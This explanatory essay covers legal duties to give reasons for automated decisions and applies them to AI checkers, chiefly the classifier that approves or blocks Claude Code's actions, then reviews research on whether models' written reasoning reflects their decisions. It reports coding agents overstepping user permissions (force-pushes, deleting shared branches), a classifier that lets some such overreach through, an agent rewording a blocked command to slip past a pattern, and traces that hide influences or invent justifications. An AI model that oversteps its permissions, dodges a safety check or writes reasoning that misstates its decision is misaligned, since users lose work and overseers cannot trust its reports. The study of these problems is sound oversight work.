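Canada's Supreme Court has done the most to connect how full a reason must be to the stakes of the decision. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his certificate, relying on an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Court found this unreasonable because the registrar had not dealt with strong legal material, much of it raised by Vavilov, suggesting that the exception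 covered only people with diplomatic privileges.

The Court held that reasons must respond to the central points a person raises, and that the more severe the consequences, the more the explanation must reflect them. It did not require reasons for every decision or an answer to every argument. Many automated refusals would still fail this standard. For example, a checker that writes its reason from the policy and the application form, without reading the applicant's covering letter, may give a true reason that ignores everything she argued.

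### Rules for automated and private decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does apply to private companies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

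The Court of Justice of the EU clarified what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a phone contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, so it could not have been the result that led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency gave no further explanation, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK took the city to court.

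The EU judges held that CK was owed an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. The agency had to explain the assessment that the phone company used, including how it differed from the one the agency had shown her. A court-appointed expert had wanted CK to receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and her value on each factor. The judges replied that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. By the same logic, a lender that forwarded a model's whole reasoning trace would probably not meet the standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

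If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much CK may see. A country cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. The expert had also proposed giving CK a list of other scores from the same period so that she could check the explanation herself. In practice, the regulator or the court will often have to make that check, and it will be only as good as their technical skill allows.

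Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee click through each refusal. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 gives no rights to companies, or to people whom the decision affects only slightly.

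Article 22 may also change. The European Commission wants to move away from the general ban on purely automated decisions, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels. An early draft by the member states appeared to drop that idea, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing text remains in force.

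The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. Article 86, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets someone significantly affected by such a decision ask the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. This right covers only the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, and Annex III excludes fraud detection from its credit category. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the consumer federation BEUC, calls for guidelines encouraging deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request,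 and to give reasons when they refuse to explain.

On the most natural reading, the right in Article 86 begins to work in December 2027, although on paper it already applies. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the summer's amendments did not move it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but the postponement doesn't mention the chapter that contains Article 86. However, the postponed rules include the ones that classify a system as high-risk, and without that classification Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

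Even then, the Act will not apply to operators of high-risk systems on the market or in service by that date unless the design changes significantly. Public authorities using such systems must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that leaves an old scoring system unchanged could therefore avoid Article 86 for years, although the GDPR would still apply.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service, such as a social network, to give a user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes her post, stops her payments or suspends her account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must cover the facts, the rule, any use of automated means and the ways to appeal. The service doesn't have to explain how its software classified the post, or give a statement to senders of bulk commercial spam. If someone reports a post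 and the service leaves it up, the service tells them the outcome but doesn't have to give them this statement.

In the United States, the credit rule in 12 CFR 1002.9 gives lenders 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of the decision. If they refuse credit, they must either state their reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender may not say merely that she failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score. The official commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored, and says that giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender can name a factor without explaining how it counted against her, so it may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short.

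Despite that weakness, the credit rule suits AI checkers better than most of the others. It applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, it protects businesses as well as individuals (though lenders have lighter duties towards larger businesses), and it discourages lenders from hiding the real reason in a long list.

### Which rules reach a company's internal checker

None of these rules require a company to give a reason when it uses an AI checker to vet its coding agent's commands, approve office purchases or decide which files an agent may open. The administrative law duties bind public bodies, and the other rules protect loan applicants, platform users and people whom the verdict significantly affects, which doesn't include a blocked coding agent.

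An internal checker can fall under the rules once its verdicts affect workers or customers. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain its decisions to cut off several drivers after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. EU payment law requires a bank that refuses a customer's payment order to tell the customer and, if possible, explain why, unless another law forbids it. US law has no general equivalent for private decisions, so a company that closes a customer's account on a model's advice may owe the customer no explanation beyond what its contract promises.

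The law can sensibly decide when to require a reason by looking at who the verdict affects, but that test is a poor guide to which verdicts can do damage. When a checker approves an agent's request to delete a customer database, there is no applicant. If the approval is wrong, the people whose records were deleted will want to know why the checker agreed, and none of these rules required anyone to have a reason ready.

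### The case for fewer reasons, and for more

Some verdicts are not worth explaining. If a checker blocks a command and the agent succeeds with a safer one a second later, a paragraph about the first attempt helps nobody. People also stop reading explanations that arrive by the thousand. From 2003, English councils had to summarise their reasons each time they granted planning permission. The government dropped the rule in 2013 as a burden with little benefit, since planning officers' reports usually contained more detail.

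Reasons can also help people get around the rules. A fraudster who learns that a bank blocked his transfer for exceeding a certain amount will send two smaller ones. A coding agent trying to finish a task may likewise rewrite a forbidden command until it no longer contains the pattern that triggered the block. Sometimes the law requires silence. American banks may not tell a customer that they have reported him to the authorities for suspicious activity.

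These objections are mostly to telling the affected person the reason. They are weaker as objections to having a reason and keeping it available to a reviewer. In CK's case, the EU judges treated trade secrets roughly this way, sending the sensitive material to an authority that could weigh it. A bank could likewise tell a customer that it is holding his payment and how to get it released, but keep the exact trigger for an auditor.

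Models can now write reasons with little effort, so effort is a weaker argument for giving a verdict without one. But checking whether a reason is faithful still takes a lot of work. An operator that demands a full explanation for every verdict may therefore end up with millions that nobody has tested, and would do better to ask for fewer and test more of them.

Kochan collects several arguments for giving more reasons: a person who expects scrutiny deliberates more carefully, and a published reason gives others something to test and commits the decision maker to treating the next similar case the same way. How far these arguments apply to AI is uncertain. Writing out the steps can improve a model's answer, as the first section explained, but what a model wrote yesterday does not commit it to anything, and it may refuse one applicant on a ground that it overlooks in the next. The commitment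 has to come from the operator, who can find and correct inconsistencies by comparing the model's reasons across cases as well as its verdicts.

It is also easy to underestimate the stakes of a verdict. CK's contract would have cost 120 euros a year, so an operator ranking verdicts by price would have put hers near the bottom. But the refusal rested on a credit assessment that other companies might also have used. A model also repeats its mistakes in similar cases, so the operator should count the stakes across all of them.

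### Why law mostly asks about refusals

Nearly all the rules that require reasons for individual decisions apply to refusals or other setbacks. The American statute covers denials, the credit rule covers adverse action, and the Digital Services Act covers a list of restrictions. The main justification is practical. A refused person has an obvious grievance and needs to know what to argue, while a successful applicant rarely asks why. Refusals are also often fewer than approvals, so explaining only refusals takes less work. Approvals are also harder to explain, because in principle the reason is that no ground for refusal applied, and there may be dozens of grounds.

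The people harmed by a wrong approval usually have no part in the decision. They may be neighbours of a building site, customers whose data an agent deletes, or a pensioner whose savings are lost in a payment that a bank's checker approved. Wrong approvals are an AI checker's false negatives, and a system that explains only its refusals leaves no record of the reasons for them. Requiring a written reason only for blocking may also bias the checker toward approval, because an operator who wants to save time or avoid complaints has some incentive to let doubtful cases pass.

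The law sometimes requires reasons for favourable decisions too. In *State Farm*, an insurer challenged a decision that relieved carmakers of a burden, and the Court made the agency justify it. The nearest English case is *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). Councillors had approved more than 500 houses in a protected landscape, against their planning officers' advice to reduce the scheme. The Court of Appeal cancelled the permission because the councillors had not properly explained their decision, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that ruling. Environmental regulations required reasons in that case, but the Supreme Court added that the common law may require them too, typically where councillors approve a controversial project against their officers' advice and depart from important policies.

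That trigger would work well for AI checkers. Most approvals are routine, so an operator can require a reason only when the checker approves an action that another system or a person has flagged, or one that nobody can undo. The reason should name the main risk and explain why the checker accepted it, which takes much less work than ruling out every ground for refusal.

Orbea and Froude propose a similar sliding scale for courts that review agencies' use of AI. Courts would look more closely where Congress left broad value judgements to the agency, where the AI did substantive analysis instead of summarising documents, and where the subject affects rights or safety. An operator can use the same idea to decide how much its checker should explain. The table below applies this idea to some typical verdicts. It goes further than current law on approvals, and it sets a minimum that any stricter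 legal duty would override.

| Verdict | Stakes | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears a mistake | Reason owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a coding agent's command when a safer one would do | Low | Yes, at once | The operator | The name of the rule, with no prose |
| Removing a user's post | Low to medium, in huge numbers | Usually | The user and her readers | The rule, the passage that broke it, any use of automation and how to appeal |
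| Holding a payment on suspicion of fraud | Medium, sometimes urgent | Usually, within hours or days | The customer and the payee | Notice of the hold and how to end it, where the law allows; the exact trigger goes to a reviewer |
| Refusing a loan, a job or a benefit | High | Partly, and often late | The applicant and her family | The few grounds that decided the case, the facts behind them and an answer to her main arguments |
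| Approving an agent's request to delete customer data | High | Often not | Customers who never hear of the request | A reason before the deletion, naming the main risk and why it is acceptable |
| Approving a grant or permit against a warning | High | With difficulty | Neighbours, rivals or the public | A reason open to those people that answers the warning |

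## Recording the verdict and its reason at the moment of decision

An operator can prove what reason a checker gave at the time of a decision only if the checker wrote it down then and somebody kept the record. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a useful case because Anthropic has described its checker in unusual detail. The agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask the user's permission before most actions, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. In March 2026 Anthropic added an "auto mode", in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and has since become the default on every plan.

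### How the checker reaches a verdict

Many actions never reach the second model. In the March design, Claude Code first lets through anything that can't change the system, such as reading or searching files, and specific commands the user has approved in advance. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because version control keeps earlier copies and the user can review the changes. Everything else goes to the second model, including most other commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and file changes elsewhere on the computer.

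The model Anthropic calls a classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a written policy in its prompt, rather than a scoring formula like the ones lenders use. It works in two stages. In the first, it answers with a single word, yes to block the action or no to allow it, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". An action that passes runs at once. If the model flags the action, it receives the same material again with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage uses more computation because the model writes out its reasoning, but it clears most of the harmless actions that the first stage stopped.

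In March the policy had more than twenty block rules, covering actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, trust unfamiliar code or services, or affect other people's work without review. The model compares the action with these rules, looks for an exception (such as installing software that the project already lists), then checks whether the user authorised the action.

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, hard rules, such as the built-in one against sending sensitive data outside, allow no exception, while other block rules give way to a listed exception or to a message in which the user specifically describes the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "clean up the repo" is not specific enough.

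### Withholding the agent's own justification

In the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge what the agent did, and worried that the agent might produce persuasive but wrong justifications, such as that the user had already implicitly approved the action.

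The company also tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the command results. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Withholding the justification makes sense here because only the user can give permission to delete something, and the agent's opinion adds nothing to that permission. The same design would be wrong for a benefits claim because the *Vavilov* standard requires the reasons to answer the claimant's central arguments.

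Even for a coding agent, the design has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a list from one it made up. Anthropic says the classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a report on whether there is any.

A known list of inputs lets an auditor reject any reason that cites something the classifier never received. Suppose an operator says the classifier approved a deletion because the agent had explained that the files were its own. If the list doesn't include that explanation, the auditor can reject the reason without examining the model.

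### How many approvals have no written reason

Anthropic tested the March system on 10,000 actions from its own employees' everyday work. The first stage flagged 8.5 percent of them. The full system blocked 0.4 percent, which is its false positive rate if all the actions were harmless.

| Outcome | Actions, about | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| First stage allowed the action | 9,150 | One word |
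| First stage flagged it, second stage allowed it | 810 | Reasoning and an approval |
| Both stages blocked it | 40 | Reasoning and a block |

About 92 percent of the approvals therefore rest on a one-word verdict with no written reason. Actions that the fixed rules let through have no written reason either, but anyone who has the rules can work out why they passed, which nobody can do for a language model's one-word answer.

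A second test used 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The full system let through about nine of them, or 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

The first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent. The other ten percentage points or so are actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage then approved, so more than half of the misses came after the model had written out its reasoning. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the model took this as permission for a force-push.

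A reviewer with the written reasoning can spot this mistake by comparing the user's words with the permission the model read into them. Only experiments can show whether the text also reflects how the model decided. But with a one-word approval, the reviewer can't even tell whether the model noticed the danger.

Anthropic's newer figures come from different tests. In one, reported in August, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which researchers had replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

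These results do not replace the 17 percent figure, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In the 52 real cases, the agent was trying to help, and the difficulty was judging how far the user's permission went. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of that judgment using deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate significantly above the one Anthropic had reported. Because the test used hard cases, that rate probably overstates the problem in everyday work.

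The August study shows that asking people instead is not a safeguard. Users now approve 97 percent of permission requests. Asking them wouldn't fill the gap in the record either, because a click on "Yes" contains no more reasoning than the classifier's one word.

### Explaining an unreasoned approval later

Suppose the first stage approves a command that deletes a customer's files, and a manager asks why. If the operator runs the first stage again, it will return only another single word. The operator can also send the case to the second stage and get a fluent paragraph, but that paragraph is an after-the-fact reason. The second stage didn't examine the command at the time, so its reasoning can't have played any part in the approval. It might even conclude that the command should not have run.

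The operator can truthfully make the more modest claim that a filter told to err towards blocking did not flag the command under the rules in force that day. Good test results would support relying on the filter, but they would not explain why deleting these files was acceptable.

Nobody will need more than that for most of the 9,150 approvals. The operator should record a proper reason for the 810 actions that the second stage cleared, because each was approved despite a warning. The model has already written its reasoning for them, so the operator only has to keep it.

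The harder cases are irreversible actions that the first stage passes without a flag. To record a reason for those, an operator would have to send them to the second stage regardless of the first verdict. This would take extra time and money, but restricting it to a short list of commands, such as deletions from shared storage, would limit both.

Blocks can lack an explanation too. According to Anthropic, by November 2026 the agent usually received only the name of the rule it had broken, such as "Data Exfiltration". The name is enough for an agent that can try a safer command, but an auditor would also want to know which facts brought the action under the rule.

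### What the record should contain

The entry below shows what a full record would look like. The request, action and grounds come from an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, and the other details are invented. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic explains that auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

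| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07, before the command ran | Whether the reason dates from the decision |
| Inputs seen | The message "clean up old branches", the full delete command and the project's standing instructions; not the agent's explanation or the list of branches it found | What the model could have relied on |
| Rule version | Built-in rules of Claude Code 2.1.305, with no company changes; copy saved | Which rules and exceptions applied that day |
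| Model version | Claude Sonnet 5, with its exact identifier and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same checker |
| Verdict | First stage: block. Second stage: block | Whether the model judged the action, and at which stage |
| Reason | The user did not say which branches to delete or mention the shared server. The deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. | Which grounds the operator has to defend and a tester should vary |
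| Recipient | The coding agent, at 10:42:09; the user saw a notice naming the rule | Who knew of the block and could respond |

The operator should save the inputs exactly as the model received them. A link to the conversation is not enough, because Claude Code condenses long conversations. If a user says "don't push" early on, the classifier will normally block pushes from then on, but Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses the conversation. An auditor who later read the full conversation would wrongly conclude that the classifier had received the instruction and failed to apply it.

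Rules and models also change quickly. In March the default rules blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, and by November they allowed it. The default classifier moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 over the same period, and users can now choose another model. If the record omits the rule and model versions, a reviewer might call an old verdict a mistake when it was correct under the rules at the time, or test it on a different model from the one that made it.

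The verdict field needs more than two values. Claude Code's log distinguishes approvals and blocks from checks that gave no usable answer or could not run. The software denies the action after either kind of failure, so it would be false to say later that the classifier had found the action dangerous. Anthropic notes, however, that a check that fails partway through can still appear in the log as a block.

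If the model wrote no reason, the reason field should read "none". An explanation obtained later belongs in a separate dated entry, with the version of any model that wrote it.

The recipient of a denial matters because an agent can look for a safer method, but only the user can confirm that they meant the branches on the shared server. If the record shows that nobody told the user, their silence does not count as agreement with the block.

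Claude Code's own log covers part of this list. According to Anthropic, it records the time of each permission decision, an identifier for the action, the outcome, its source (such as a user's click or an automatic decision), the classifier's verdict and the software's version number. With detailed logging on, it also records the command and, for a block under a single built-in rule, the name of that rule. It has no field for a written reason, and Anthropic doesn't list one for the classifier's model.

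An organisation also has to set up the export to receive the log, and by default the export leaves out the text of users' messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code keeps full session transcripts on the user's machine but deletes them after 30 days unless someone changes the setting.

For denials, an operator can do better by attaching a small program that runs whenever auto mode refuses an action. Anthropic documents that Claude Code passes the program the action, its identifier and the reason for the denial. The program can save all three, but it does not run for approvals. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that roughly 10 percent of session transcripts at the software company Gusto since mid-May included a denial. A log of denials alone would have contained nothing about the other 90 percent, including any harmful action the classifier let through.

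Full records can expose passwords or customers' data contained in commands and messages. An operator can keep the entry short and store the complete inputs separately, where only auditors can open them. It can also save complete inputs only for actions that the first stage flagged or that are irreversible. Either way, the agent should not be able to edit the record. One of Claude Code's default rules blocks it from writing to its own session transcripts.

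### The logging rules in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but specifies little about what they must contain. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The summer's amendments postponed these duties to December 2027.

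The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. They do not have to include the rule version or a written reason. Because the input is required only when the system finds a match, the minimum log will not contain the image of someone the system should have recognised but missed.

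Vetting a coding agent's commands is not normally a high-risk use under the Act, so Claude Code's 30-day default would not breach these rules. They apply more clearly to a lender's credit model. The lender will have to keep logs, but Article 12 does not require it to record a reason for each refusal, even though Article 86 may entitle the applicant to an explanation of the decision's main elements. A lender that saved only inputs and scores would have to compose that explanation after the applicant asked for it.

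The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the EU judges' decision. A log kept for only six months could have been deleted long before then.

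## Checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it decided

A saved reasoning trace proves what a model wrote and when, but even careful reading can't establish whether the model decided for the stated reasons. Researchers have tested this by planting clues in questions and checking whether the trace mentions them, and by cutting or altering the trace to see whether the answer changes. They have also tried to read the decision from the model's internal state before it writes anything.

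Most of these experiments use exam questions, because the answers are easy to compare across thousands of runs. Hardly any involve a model that approves or blocks something, so applying their results to AI checkers takes some inference.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the trace

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations defended the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

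Those models wrote their steps only because the prompt asked for them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint and, where the hint changed the answer, checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. The traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

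Young (2026) ran a similar test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models with public weights. He gave the models 498 exam questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7 percent of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this difference, but the rate also depended heavily on the kind of hint.

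| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The models' written reasoning was most likely to mention hints that looked like cheating and least likely to mention ordinary social pressure. But AI checkers will encounter social pressure far more often than hints of that kind. For example, a request may mention that a senior manager has already agreed to it, or a file returned on appeal may contain the model's own earlier refusal. If these results carry over to AI checkers, either could affect the verdict without appearing in the trace.

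The percentages are less reliable than the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8 percent in Young's, while James Chua and Owain Evans, whose figures Barez and colleagues cite, put it at 59 percent. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that he defined an acknowledgement more broadly. The grading method also affects the score. When Young replaced the language model that graded the traces with a keyword search backed by a panel of other models, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. A supplier that advertises a high disclosure rate should therefore have to publish its hints and grading method too.

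Chance can also distort the count. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may give different answers and explanations each time it is asked the same question. Young used the setting that makes answers vary least, but he ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint, so a few of the switches he counted may have had nothing to do with the hint. Running each version several times would show how often the answer changes by chance.

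Young also compared the trace with the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6 percent of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked for a list of influences. Either way, a refused applicant normally sees only something like the final answer. An operator that saves the refusal letter but discards the trace may therefore lose the only written sign of what affected the decision.

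### Cutting and altering the trace

A hint test can show that a trace leaves something out, but not whether the written steps affected the answer. To test that, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a large Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer with no trace as with the whole trace, the answer was probably fixed before the steps were written.

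On three sets of school-level science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time. On a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60 percent of the time, so the same model relied on its written steps far more for algebra than for science. How much the trace improved accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. On a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet the model relied on it more there than on any other set except algebra.

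In a second version, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the trace and let the model continue. In one problem, 30 percent of a fictional population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2 percent. After the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model worked out 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead of 7.2. The changed answer shows that the model used its written steps in this case.

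They also replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, in case the model was merely using the extra text as time to compute. Accuracy didn't improve, which suggests that the content of the steps was what helped. But Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which models learned, with suitable training, to solve harder problems while producing meaningless filler. They also warn that a trace with a step deleted may look unlike anything the model would write, so the answer could change because the text is strange and not because the missing step mattered.

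Removing a model's reasoning trace and altering it can give opposite results. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. When they replaced the trace with dots, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They then replaced it with a trace containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, this flipped more than half of every model's answers, even though the models had little need for a trace on those questions. A model that can answer without written steps can evidently still follow bad ones it is given.

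#### Hard questions and easy ones

The pattern Lanham and colleagues found also appears in much stronger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of questions, one that mostly requires recall and one that covers graduate-level science. They stopped each trace at many points and made the model answer. They also asked a second model whether each partial trace indicated a final answer.

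On the recall questions, the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could find a conclusion in the text. DeepSeek-R1 was writing as if it were still working out the problem. On the science questions, the forced answers and the second model's guesses improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these two rates of improvement, where zero means the rates were the same. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.505 on recall and 0.010 on science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.334 and 0.185, so its text lagged somewhat behind its answer even on the hard science questions.

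A checker probably handles some cases it can decide without written reasoning and others where it relies on that reasoning. Deciding whether "clean up the PR" permits a force-push takes little calculation, and a model may settle it on first reading. Working out whether a claimant with three part-time jobs earned too much in a given quarter takes several steps, so if the written reasoning contains the sums, the model is more likely to have used them to reach its result. An operator could test this on a sample of its own cases by making the model give a verdict before it finishes reasoning.

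The second stage of Claude Code's checker writes out its reasoning and clears most of the actions that the first stage flags. These reversals alone don't show that the reasoning changes verdicts, because the two stages also have different instructions, which might account for most of them. Running the second stage's instructions without any written reasoning would separate the two effects.

#### Is a silent trace an unfaithful one?

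*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses trace-editing to challenge the hint test. They argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a large computation. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the traces failed. When they replaced the failed traces with dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and 72 percent changed in one setting with a larger model, so those traces had contributed to the answer.

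They also had the models write 128 traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was nearly 90 percent for one model but below 50 percent for the other two. With hints hidden in tags or marked by black squares, generating more traces hardly raised that chance. The model that graded these traces caught only 31 percent of mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their trace-editing tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

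In their most interesting experiment, they took a reasoning trace that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that didn't mention the hint, and attached it to the original question with the hint removed. When the hint had been the professor's opinion, the hinted answer still became more likely in all three small models. So the hint had affected the answer through the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava offer this as a partial defence of traces. Scientifically it is one, but it's closer to bad news for a person whom a model has refused. Suppose an applicant's postcode makes a lender's model describe her job as insecure, and that description leads to the refusal. Removing the trace would have changed the result, but the trace doesn't mention the postcode, which was the operative reason. Fifteen other traces might have mentioned it, but they can't help her because the lender saved only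 one.

### Reading the decision before the reasoning begins

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. If a probe can predict what the model will do before the model has written anything, the written reasoning may be a justification for a choice the model had already made.

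Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tried this on decisions to call a tool, which means running an outside program such as a weather service instead of replying in text. They used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests needed a tool and others couldn't be met with the tools provided. The probes read the activations just before the first word of reasoning. They scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set and above 0.90 in the fourth, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The early prediction also matched the prediction from a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

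A good prediction doesn't prove that the model had decided. If a user asks for a song and the only tool available adjusts the volume, an outside reader could also guess that the model won't call it. The researchers therefore tried to change the decision by altering the model's activations. They took the average activations when the model called a tool and subtracted the average when it didn't. This gives a direction, *v*, that points towards calling a tool. While the model ran, they added α*v* to its activations, where α sets the strength of the push and a negative α pushes away from calling a tool. The table shows the results at full strength, with 100 new requests for each figure.

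| Model and test set | Had called a tool, now didn't | Had not called a tool, now did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A push of similar size in an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, changed no decisions. The effect was therefore specific to tool calls, although it was mostly absent in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call.

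The most troubling result is how the traces justified the changed decisions. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control, Qwen3-4B at first reasoned correctly that it couldn't. Under the push, it noted the same mismatch, then treated the volume control as if it could play the song and set the volume to 100. Two other language models sorted such traces into categories and agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which the push had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the trace contained an invented fact, setting or user wish that supported the call. In the other five, the trace mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

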